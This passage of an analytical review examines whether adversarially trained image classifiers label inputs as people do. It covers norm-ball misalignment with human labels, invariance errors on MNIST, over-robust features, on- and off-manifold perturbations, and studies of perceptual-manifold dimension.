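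The two explanations may also describe successive steps of one process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that adversarial training makes the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis drop features. Storing fewer features requires less overlap between them. To test which features are dropped, Elimadi built data with 30 strong features, scaled by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2 to represent non-robust features. At each of four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, while the conventionally trained network dropped none at two of those levels.

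This sequence fits the view that robustness brings networks closer to people, since the fragile evidence goes first and a tidier representation follows. But the experiment's settings nearly guarantee this result. The attacker's budget is at least about 0.9 and a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack can be several times larger than any weak feature. The network's task is also just to copy its input, so there are no classes or human labels for it to match. Elimadi names real networks as the next step, where someone would have to show that the features that disappear under adversarial training are ones people do not use.

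## The case that norm balls do not follow human labels

The feature account assumes that people ignore the perturbations a network learns to ignore. If a norm ball contains a change that alters the human label, adversarial training teaches the network to keep the original label on an input that people would label differently, even if the training also removes fragile patterns.

Researchers first used norm balls because copying a label to nearby points saves asking people about each one. According to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, the 2014 panda paper used norm balls as a toy problem, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder ones. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers. Gilmer and colleagues judged that this hope had failed. The best defences optimised the norm-ball score directly, and their robustness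 did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack.

Norms rank changes to an image differently from the way people do. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, describe small photographs of a dog and a horse that each look much the same after a slight rotation and shift, although at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed and the ℓ2 distance from the original was at least 15.83. Tramèr and colleagues show the opposite case, in which a pineapple replaces the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph at an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Gilmer and colleagues point out that choosing a larger ε doesn't help, because at any given distance some images look obviously different from the original and others take people a long time to tell apart from it.

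### The dilemma

Tramèr and colleagues turn this complaint into an argument about every possible radius. They call a distance aligned with human labels if, for any image x, every image that people put in the same class is closer to x than every image that they don't. With h for the human label, alignment means that

$$h(x_1)=h(x)\neq h(x_2)\;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{dist}(x,x_1)<\mathrm{dist}(x,x_2)$$

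They also define the size of the smallest perturbation that moves x from its class y to another class, where ⊥ stands for "no class":

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : h(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Suppose the norm is misaligned at x, an image that people label y. Let x₂ be the nearest image with a different class, at distance ε\*(x). Because of the misalignment, some image x₁ is farther from x than x₂ is, but people also label it y. Now suppose a classifier is robust at x with radius ε.

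- If ε is below ε\*(x), then x₁ is outside the ball. Robustness places no constraint on the classifier's answer there, so it may make a sensitivity error.
- If ε is above ε\*(x), then x₂ is inside the ball. The classifier must answer y, so it makes an invariance error.

No radius rules out both errors. A large radius makes one certain, but a small radius only leaves the other possible, and the feature account in effect predicts that training in a small ball will also correct the answer at x₁.

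Gilmer and colleagues tested that prediction on the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3. They left every pixel within two steps of a bright stroke unchanged and altered the rest of the background freely. People can still read the digits, but the network misclassified all of them. Drawing random straight lines across the image also caused errors, after a median of six tries. A ball big enough to contain the background changes would also contain images of other digits.

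The two errors can also occur on different inputs, so a test for one can miss the other. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) built a task with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, where a point's class is the sphere it lies on. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates, and it is still nearly always right. An attacker can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only the ignored coordinates, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. Sensitivity attacks that keep each point on its own sphere never succeed on the inner sphere, so a standard robustness test there would find no fault.

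### Why no simple distance escapes it

A distance fully aligned with human labels would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

Suppose someone has an aligned distance. Store one labelled example per class, a₁ to a_C, and take a new image x that people label y. The stored example a_y has the same human label as x and the others do not, so alignment gives

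$$\mathrm{dist}(x,a_y)<\mathrm{dist}(x,a_j)\quad\text{for every } j\neq y$$

The nearest stored example therefore always has the correct label. For MNIST, ten stored images, one of each digit, would be enough to label every legible handwritten digit. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 for two images that it puts in the same class and 1 otherwise.

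The proof is sound, but full alignment is a very strict condition. Every readable 3, however slanted or thick, would have to be closer to a given 3 than any 8 is. A robustness test requires only that its balls contain no change of label, and any norm meets that condition when ε is small enough. So the lemma rules out a distance that would make robustness equivalent to labelling as people do, but there could still be distances that are better than the usual norms, such as those learned from human judgements of similarity.

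### What people see inside the balls

Sharif and colleagues tested how soon people change their labels as images are altered, using 399 online participants. One group labelled unaltered images. Another labelled adversarial images made to fool a network, with no attempt to mislead people. The third group labelled images that the researchers had altered to mislead people as well, using a similar perturbation budget. The researchers edited the digits by hand, and for the photographs they steered the attack toward images that scored low on structural similarity to the original, a standard measure of perceived image quality.

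| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the participants' average accuracy on the original labels. Both sets of ℓ2 perturbations had the same length, so the fall from 89% to 57% is due to their direction alone. On the digits, the network attack changed 4.90% of the pixels on average, and the hand edits changed 4.48%, or about 35 of 784. An ℓ0 ball large enough to contain the typical network attack therefore also contains a typical hand edit that changes the digit.

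The photographs are weaker evidence. An ℓ2 radius of 6 is twelve times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people. They also chose images that the network no longer gave the original label, so these are not invariance errors.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the invariance errors themselves. They made label-changing digits without reference to any network, then checked how different networks classified them. For the ℓ0 norm, they started from an MNIST test image, say an 8, and proceeded as follows:

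1. Take all the training images of other digits, and rotate, shift, shear and resize them by amounts that should not change their labels.
2. Find the transformed image that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. It might be a 3.
3. Mark the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8, and use a generative model of digits to pick out the most convincing result.

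Changing one cluster of pixels is often enough, such as the strokes that close the left side of an 8. The successful images differed from their originals in 25.9 pixels on average, about 3% of the pixels in the image. For the ℓ∞ norm, the researchers chose a target digit that suited the original (a 7 or a 4 for every 1) and moved each pixel toward it by up to 0.3 or 0.4. One of them also edited 50 random test images by hand in a drawing program that enforced the limit.

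Forty people then each labelled 100 images, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

| Attack | Human label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The jump between the two hand-made sets makes sense given their perturbation limits. At 0.3, an editor can draw a new stroke at 30% brightness and dim an old one to 70%, so the old digit still dominates. At 0.4, the new stroke can reach 40% and the old one can drop to 60%, which makes them much closer in brightness.

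The automated rates are uncertain because the published counts disagree. Tramèr and colleagues report that, of 100 ℓ0 images, 55 changed label, 34 kept it and 18 produced no consensus, which adds up to 107. An earlier version of the study, a 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues with the same five researchers, gives 48 instead of 55 in its text, which brings the total to 100. It also gives 14 instead of 21 for the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3. The higher numbers may include images on which a new digit merely got the most votes. With either count, people saw a different digit in roughly half of the ℓ0 images.

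### How robust networks label the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues measured how often each network gave the new label to the digits whose human label had changed. ABS classifies a digit by how well a generative model of each class can reproduce it, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white. An asterisk marks a change beyond what the defence was designed for.

| Network | ℓ0 (55 images) | ℓ∞ = 0.3 (21 images) | ℓ∞ = 0.4 (37 images) |
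|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ0-robust, sparse Fourier method | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ = 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 = 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

All the networks agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. Binary-ABS had a published robust accuracy of 60% at a perturbation limit of 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the altered digits within that limit.

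A certified network did no better. Zhang and colleagues had proved that their network kept the correct label for at least 87% of MNIST test images under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On all 100 automated images at that radius, including those whose human label had not changed, it returned the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. Both agreement rates equal the share of images on which the attack had not changed the human label, so the network seems to have returned the original label almost every time, as it was certified to do.

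At a radius of 0.4, people changed their label for 88% of the hand-edited test images. A classifier that always gave the human label would fail the robustness test on those images, so its exact robust accuracy on the whole set could be at most 12%. At 0.3 the ceiling is 74%, but the adversarially trained network scores 92% against projected gradient descent. A very high score at these radii is therefore evidence that a network does not label as people do.

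It is harder to tell from the table whether robust networks do worse than ordinary ones, because the answer depends on which ordinary network is used. In the 2019 version by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended baseline agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 digits and none of the ℓ∞ digits, so ABS and the ℓ∞-trained network agreed with people slightly more often than the baseline did on ℓ0. The robust networks' ℓ0 figures are identical in the two versions. One column also has only 21 images, so 33% there means seven digits.

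Tramèr and colleagues have better evidence from a set of networks that shared one architecture and differed in their training radius. Agreement with people on the altered digits fell as the ℓ∞ radius rose from 0 to 0.4. The same happened with ℓ1 training and the ℓ0 digits. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. The dilemma predicts invariance errors only inside the training ball, but a network trained at 0.2 misses more changes of digit at 0.3 than an undefended network does, even though it has almost no robustness at that radius (6% against projected gradient descent).

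### Invariance in ordinary networks

Conventionally trained networks also make invariance errors. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea with such networks in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, and set no limit on the size of the change. They used an invertible network, which keeps all the information in an image until its last step. Its output consists of the class scores and a remainder that does not affect the decision. They combined the scores of one image with the remainder of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but received exactly the scores of the first. This worked for almost any pair of images on MNIST and ImageNet, and a gradient-based search produced similar results on a standard ResNet-152.

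They blame the usual training loss, which does not encourage a network to use more evidence once it has enough to predict the label. To show this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that indicated the digit. A ResNet could then learn the labels from the pixel without using the digit's shape. It made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test images, which lacked the pixel. A new loss that penalises class information in the unused remainder cut the invertible network's error rate on this test from 57.1% to 34.7%.

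Engstrom and colleagues found that in adversarially trained networks, unlike in standard ones, it is hard to find two very different pictures with the same representation. This seems to conflict with the claim that robustness increases invariance, but Tramèr and colleagues regard the two findings as independent. Engstrom's group examined internal layers under large changes, while the MNIST study examined output labels under small ones. A robust network may well represent the extra stroke that turns a 3 into an 8 and still label the image a 3. If so, the reconstructed images that support the feature account are weak evidence of where the network puts the boundary between classes.

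### Overly robust features

Networks that ignore changes turning one digit into another can still do well on the test set, even though one would expect them to confuse real digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of datasets. Over-robustness doesn't lower test accuracy if the dataset lacks images that would reveal it, and MNIST's digits are all centred, straightened and nearly black and white.

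Their model of this has two classes, z = +1 and z = −1, and inputs with d + 2 features:

$$x_1=\frac z2,\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}+z&\text{with probability }\frac{1+1/k}{2}\\-z&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\tfrac{z}{\sqrt d},\,k\right)$$

The human label is the sign of x₁. In the world at large, k is big. With k = 100, x₂ matches the human label 50.5% of the time, so it is practically useless. But whoever compiles the dataset removes unusual inputs, which lowers k to just above 1. With k = 1.1, x₂ matches the human label 95.5% of the time.

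An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.99 can always reverse the sign of x₁, which is either +0.5 or −0.5, so a classifier that uses x₁ has zero robust accuracy. The attacker can't reverse the sign of x₂, which is either +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses x₂ keeps about 95% robust accuracy. Anyone selecting for robustness at this radius would choose x₂ and discard the feature that defines the class. The attacker could then change the human label of any input without changing the classifier's answer. In this model x₂ is an overly robust feature, the counterpart of the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues.

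The task as written doesn't support Tramèr and colleagues' further claim that the most accurate classifier on this dataset is fragile because it adds up the many weak features from x₃ onward. Since x₁ gives the human label exactly, a classifier can ignore everything else without losing accuracy and withstand any change below 0.5. The claim holds only if x₁ is hard to learn, an option they mention in a footnote. The argument about x₂ doesn't depend on this claim.

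One plausible example of such a feature is the number of pixels brighter than one half. This count is presumably a poor guide to whether a handwritten digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive. A perturbation of 0.4 cannot move a black or white pixel past one half, so the count is robust to it. Jacobsen and colleagues made the same point in 2019 with a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. The classifier is highly robust in the ℓ∞ norm, but it treats certain images of a 1 and a 4 as identical.

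If overly robust features come from narrow data, broader data should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker that first rotated and shifted each digit a little, then added ℓ∞ noise. High robust accuracy became harder to reach as the noise limit grew, as one would hope, because the network could no longer ignore changes that turned one digit into another as easily. The networks also agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained against large perturbations still agreed less often than an undefended network did.

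### Later tests

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated the MNIST comparison with a single architecture and 100 of the hand-altered digits from the original study. Adversarial training with a perturbation bound of 0.3 raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 88.9% but lowered agreement with human labels on the altered digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. This confirms the effect on networks, but because the study reused the original digits, it adds no new evidence about how people label such images.

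Rauter and colleagues then tried to remove the error by training. Ten people labelled 500 automatically altered digits, and the network trained on these together with ordinary adversarial examples. It reached 79.0% robust accuracy and 71.0% agreement with people. At one point during training the two figures were 87% and 76%, close to the best that either kind of network had reached alone, though they picked that point from an unstable run. So a good part of the loss at 0.3 was avoidable, at least on this test. Human labels were essential. When an undefended network trained on labels that the digit-altering algorithm had assigned, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

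Text classifiers show a similar trade-off, but only under some training methods. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing words with synonyms should not change the answer, but replacing one word with its antonym usually should. Training with random synonym swaps cut the success rate of synonym attacks on the language model BERT from 36% to 11%. Antonym attacks, which succeed when the model keeps its old answer, rose from 56% to 63% on BERT, and rose to 67% on a related model, RoBERTa. Under more conventional adversarial training, synonym attacks on BERT succeeded 22% of the time and the success rate of antonym attacks hardly changed. Chen and colleagues also trained BERT to keep synonym versions close to the original sentence and antonym versions far from it. Synonym attacks then succeeded 26%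 of the time and antonym attacks 34%, both below the rates for ordinary training.

Studies with people can test only a few hundred images, but researchers using synthetic graphs can compute the correct label after any change and so measure how much of a robustness score is spurious. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) reports that, in one setting, 43% of the robustness credited to a perfectly robust classifier under a weak attack came from graphs whose correct label had changed. This share shrinks as the data attached to each node become more informative, because an attacker must then alter more of the graph to change the correct label.

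### Are MNIST's radii too large to matter?

The obvious objection to the digit experiments is that their ℓ∞ balls are too large. A radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 that is usual for CIFAR-10. MNIST can tolerate more, since its pixels are nearly all black or white, and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that attackers need much longer perturbations to fool networks on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. A fairer comparison divides each radius by the distance between classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training images of different classes as 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a radius of 0.3 is 41% of that distance and 0.4 is 54%, while 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is 15%. Figures from a smaller sample of MNIST in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*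 (2020) lead to a similar ratio between the two datasets.

The distance between classes in a dataset is a poor guide to a safe radius. The nearest training image of another class is 0.737 away, but people see another digit in some images only 0.3 away. These images lie between the images in the dataset, so the dataset's labels don't reveal them.

So the objection succeeds in part. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust in large balls, and they expect the trade-off to appear on other datasets once networks become similarly robust there. Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, already account for perturbations that change the human label when they train at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. But the MNIST radius that corresponds to 8/255 is about 0.1, and none of the digit studies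 shows people changing their label within that distance of the original. The networks trained at radii below 0.1 did miss more changes of digit than an undefended network, but those changes measured 0.3 or 0.4, well outside the balls in which the networks had trained.

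## The case that robustness and generalisation are separate properties

Some of the networks in the digit studies failed on changes several times larger than any they had trained against. Almost all possible inputs lie outside the balls that a robustness score covers. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 spans at most 16/255 of each pixel value's range. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so the ball fills at most (16/255)^3072 of the input space, or about one part in 10^3,694. The balls around all 10,000 test images together fill at most about one part in 10^3,690.

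Measuring the problem by volume exaggerates it, because nearly all of that space is noise in which people see no class. But the space also contains every photograph that is not in the test set. People who take the third position therefore regard robustness as real and useful, but as weak evidence about the labels a network gives elsewhere.

### Perturbations on and off the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, divided perturbations by whether the altered picture could still have come from the source of the dataset. The pictures that a source can produce, usually called the data manifold, form a thin, curved set inside the space of all pixel arrays. A handwritten 3 that is slanted a little more is still plausible handwriting, so the change stays on the manifold. Shifting every background pixel by its own small amount takes the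 picture off the manifold, because no pen would make the result.

Searching along the manifold requires some description of it. Stutz and colleagues used a generative model, whose decoder turns a short code z into a picture, so that small changes to the code give other plausible pictures. To attack an image x, they found a code for it, searched for the small change ζ to the code that most increased the classifier's loss, and decoded the result:

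$$\max_{\|\zeta\|\le\eta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)$$

An ordinary attack solves the same problem but adds the perturbation directly to the pixels. Here the limit η applies to the code, so the attack can move a whole pen stroke at once, even though that changes many pixels a lot.

Stutz and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on synthetic images whose manifold they knew, and on handwritten characters, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold, but others existed on it. They classed the on-manifold examples as generalisation errors, because a misclassified picture that the source could have produced could also have appeared in the test set. Training on such pictures raised test accuracy, much as extra realistic data would. Ordinary robustness isn't inherently tied to accuracy in this way, because test images don't contain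 off-manifold perturbations. They concluded that a network can be both accurate and robust.

On real photographs, this method is limited by the quality of the generative model, and it assumes that a small change in the code doesn't change the human label. The basic distinction still holds despite these problems. Test accuracy and robust accuracy are measured on mostly different inputs, so a network can improve on one without improving on the other.

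Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved in a simple setting that a network can generalise well without being robust. Their data vary in d dimensions but lie in a space of D dimensions, in clusters that each have a small random offset. The offsets reach into the D − d directions in which the data otherwise hardly vary, and a conventionally trained two-layer network gives some weight to those directions. On data from the clusters, this weight acts like a constant added to the score and does no harm, so the network classifies new data correctly with near certainty. But an attacker can exploit the weight, and the perturbation needed to change the network's answer shrinks as D − d grows, towards zero for the ℓ∞ norm.

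Real image sets vary in far fewer dimensions than they are stored in. Using three methods, Haldar and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 varies locally in 9 to 32 dimensions, out of 3,072. Their theorem implies that storing the same pictures at a needlessly high resolution makes a network less robust without affecting its accuracy. The theorem depends on strong assumptions, including that the centres of clusters lie at nearly right angles to one another.

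Haldar and colleagues also assume that people can see on-manifold attacks and are not misled by off-manifold ones. The digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand don't fit the second assumption. Their grey strokes take them off MNIST's manifold, yet at a radius of 0.4 people read most of them as different digits from the originals.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the two properties are fully separate. In many dimensions, even rare errors can lie close to almost every input. Suppose the data cover a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of it. Even if all the errors sit in one cap, which keeps them as far as possible from everything else, a typical point is only about 0.14 from an error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. Robustness on such data therefore requires an extremely low error rate. In 20 dimensions, a cap covering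 the same fraction of the sphere is about 0.7 from a typical point. If the estimates of the dimension of natural images are roughly right, the argument is much weaker for errors on the manifold of real pictures.

Researchers still use the distinction. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) splits a network's robust risk into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, and bounds the off-manifold part by the tiny probability of the regions it covers. The bound is reasonable for images that occur by chance, but an attacker deliberately chooses improbable ones.

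### What a network confidently calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, dropped the ball altogether and asked which inputs, anywhere in pixel space, a network confidently assigns to a class. They call the set of these inputs the network's perceptual manifold for class c:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>p_0\}$$

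Here p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c, and the threshold p₀ is 0.9. Nobody can list the members of this set, so they sampled it:

1. Start from pure noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Move the image along the gradient that increases the log-probability of class c.
3. Return any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability passes the threshold.

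They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, this estimate equals k. The other estimate, two nearest neighbours (2NN), compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In d dimensions, the second is more than μ times as far away as the first with probability μ^−d. For μ = 1.1, that is about 15% of samples in 20 dimensions and practically none in 500. With limited samples, this method underestimates high dimensions, so its figures for networks are lower bounds.

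| CIFAR-10 images of one class | Participation ratio | 2NN |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Sampled from a conventional network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Sampled from the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The conventional network has 94.78% test accuracy and 0% robust accuracy on RobustBench. On ImageNet, where the threshold was 0.8, samples from a conventional ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 in a space of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs.

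Salvatore and colleagues got similar results from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions instead of fixed class labels. For the caption "a photo of a bedroom" the participation ratio exceeded 135,000, and a string of random letters gave much the same figure. However, they required a similarity of 0.6 between picture and caption, whereas real photographs typically reach about 0.3 with simple captions. Manifolds defined this way contain hardly any real photographs, so they are an odd measure of how CLIP represents a bedroom.

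The samples from conventional networks look like noise to people. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently label exponentially more inputs as "cat" than people do. They call this "exponential misalignment".

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues think this also explains adversarial examples. If the "cat" manifold fills almost the whole space, then every picture of a dog must be close to it. They worked this out for a manifold shaped like a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the D-dimensional pixel cube. For a random point x, the expected squared distance to the ellipsoid is approximately

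$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}^2\big]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\;\sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R_{\mathrm{eff}}\Big\}^2$$

where R_eff is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, the point and the ellipsoid's centre are two independent numbers between 0 and 1, and their squared difference averages 1/6. The second term covers points that lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining directions.

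With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6 ≈ 509, so the point is about 22.6 away. The average squared distance between two random points in the cube is only slightly larger, at 512. With d = 3,060, the first term is 12/6 = 2, which gives a distance of about 1.4. The corners of the usual ℓ∞ ball are 1.74 from its centre, so in this model an attack could reach a conventional network's manifold but would fall far short of a 20-dimensional one. The second term can add to the distance if the ellipsoid is small. Salvatore and colleagues give a squared distance of about 50 even for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, for which the first term is zero.

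The formula explains much less about networks that are already fairly robust. For d = 250, the first term alone gives a distance to the manifold of about 21.7, more than twelve times the distance to the ball's farthest corner. Yet attacks within that ball succeed on more than a quarter of test images, even against the best CIFAR-10 networks. The formula treats photographs as random points and manifolds as ellipsoids, and neither assumption is accurate. An attack also only has to make another class more probable than the right one, which takes much less than 90% confidence.

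### The trend across eighteen networks

If the geometric account is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, including one by Bartoldson and colleagues and one by Addepalli and colleagues. Both dimension estimates fell clearly as robust accuracy rose, although none of the networks was trained to reduce them. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

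The distance from random noise to the manifold also grew. For conventional networks the squared distance was close to zero, so a barely visible change to almost any noise image made the network classify it confidently as a cat or a truck. For the networks with the lowest-dimensional manifolds it was about 600, a distance of over 24. These distances come from a gradient search, so shorter routes may exist. Distances from photographs were slightly smaller and followed the same pattern.

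This result is a problem for a strict version of the third position. The robust networks trained on perturbations that reach at most 1.74 from a photograph, but their answers also improved on pure noise, which is far from any photograph. People see no class in noise, and it is much harder to make the robust networks assign one. Something the networks learned inside the balls therefore carried over to inputs outside them, as the feature account predicts.

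But it carried over only partly. Salvatore and colleagues looked at samples from four of the networks:

| Robust accuracy | Classes with recognisable samples | Participation ratio of those classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | – |
| 43.21% | none | – |
| 60.04% | dog, horse | 307, 289 |
| 71.07% | horse, dog, deer | 140, 133, 80 |

In the network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and every sample looked like noise. Even in the most robust of the four networks, people would recognise none of the samples for seven of the ten classes, though the network was at least 90% confident in each sample.

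The samples differ from photographs in other ways too. In natural images, broad patches of light and dark carry much more power than fine detail, and power falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency. Samples from conventional networks have equal power at all frequencies, like white noise. Samples from robust networks come closer to the natural pattern but don't reach it. But the main directions in which they vary match those of photographs hardly better than chance.

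### What the dimension estimates measure

The figure of 3,060 says less about the network than it seems to. The sampling starts from uniform noise, and for a conventional network it stops almost where it started. Pure noise varies equally in all directions, so a million noise images that have never been near a network would have a participation ratio of about

$$\frac{3072}{1+3072/10^6}\approx 3063$$

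since a finite sample slightly lowers the estimate. Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million samples, so their estimate is practically that of the noise they began with. It does confirm that there is a confident "cat" right next to almost any noise image, which is a real and striking difference from people. It doesn't count the dimensions of the set of all such images. A search that started from plain-coloured pictures, which vary in only three dimensions, might give a much lower figure.

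The human estimate has the opposite problem. Salvatore and colleagues based it on photographs, but people also say "cat" to pictures that no camera would produce. If we made a million copies of one cat photograph, each with its own faint noise in every pixel, people would call all of them cats, and their participation ratio would again be about 3,063. If we added the same noise to a varied collection of cat photographs, the ratio would stay near 10, because the photographs differ from each other by much more than the noise. Both collections belong to the set of pictures that people call "cat", but neither figure is the dimension of that set. In the strict sense the set has all 3,072 dimensions, because people would still call a picture a cat after a small enough change in any direction. The set that a network labels "cat" also has all 3,072 dimensions, for any network whose probabilities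 change smoothly with the pixels.

Adding irrelevant content can greatly raise the participation ratio of even varied photographs. People can easily recognise a cat in a 112 × 112 photograph placed in the middle of a 224 × 224 picture whose remaining area is filled with noise. If the photographs alone have a participation ratio of 20 and a typical spread of 0.25 per pixel value, the framed ones have a ratio of about 500. This is still far below 130,000, and nobody would call the noise by itself a cat. So the gap between people and conventional networks is probably real, but its size depends heavily on which pictures are sampled. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks have a ratio of around 250, and it is hard to be sure how much of a gap in dimension remains for them. Their unrecognisable samples are better evidence that they disagree with people than the dimension estimate is.

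The inference from dimension to "exponentially many" inputs is also weak, because a set can have full dimension and pass close to every point in the cube while taking up almost none of its volume. Salvatore and colleagues estimated dimensions and distances, but their only approximation of volume treated the manifold as an ellipsoid.

Two of the same researchers had earlier found the opposite trend. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, cut random flat slices through pixel space and searched each slice for an image that the network would assign to a given class with at least 50% probability. If the search needs slices of d* dimensions to succeed reliably, the effective dimension of the class is 3,072 − d*. By this measure, classes in a conventional CIFAR-10 network had more than 3,000 dimensions. Classes had higher dimensions in networks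 that had more training data, had wider layers, or were more robust to random noise and common corruptions such as blur. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which cannot generalise at all, had lower-dimensional classes.

The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, since they measured dimension differently and Fort and colleagues did not test resistance to attacks. But if shuffling the labels also lowers the dimension, a low dimension is not by itself a sign that a classifier agrees with people.

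The two studies also disagree about photographs. Fort and colleagues report a participation ratio of about 260 for a single CIFAR-10 class, while the later study reports about 10. If the higher figure were correct, the most robust networks would already match natural images. But it conflicts with Fort and colleagues' own finding that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance within a class, which limits the participation ratio to at most 98/0.9² ≈ 121. The estimate of 10 is therefore more believable.

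### Which property causes the other

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that networks cannot become fully robust until their perceptual manifolds shrink to human size. The results from the 18 networks are consistent with this, but the networks also differ in architecture, size, training method and amount of data, any of which could have affected both robustness and manifold dimension.

Part of the trend could reflect how confident the networks are, rather than where they draw the boundaries between classes, because the sampling uses a confidence threshold of 0.9. Conventional networks are often at least 95% confident in their answers on CIFAR-10, while robust ones are typically 60–70% confident in test images that they classify correctly. The threshold therefore excludes most of the photographs that a robust network gets right, and the sampling has to alter noise much more to reach it. Dividing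 a network's raw scores by a constant greater than 1 would lower its confidence and so shrink its perceptual manifold, but leave its exact robust accuracy unchanged.

Separating these explanations would take an intervention, such as training networks to have lower-dimensional manifolds without showing them any attacks, then testing whether they had become robust. Matching the networks' typical confidence before comparing them would be an easier first check. Neither would show that people and the networks label inputs outside the norm balls the same way, which requires asking people to label such inputs.

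## Do human labels stay fixed inside the balls used in practice?

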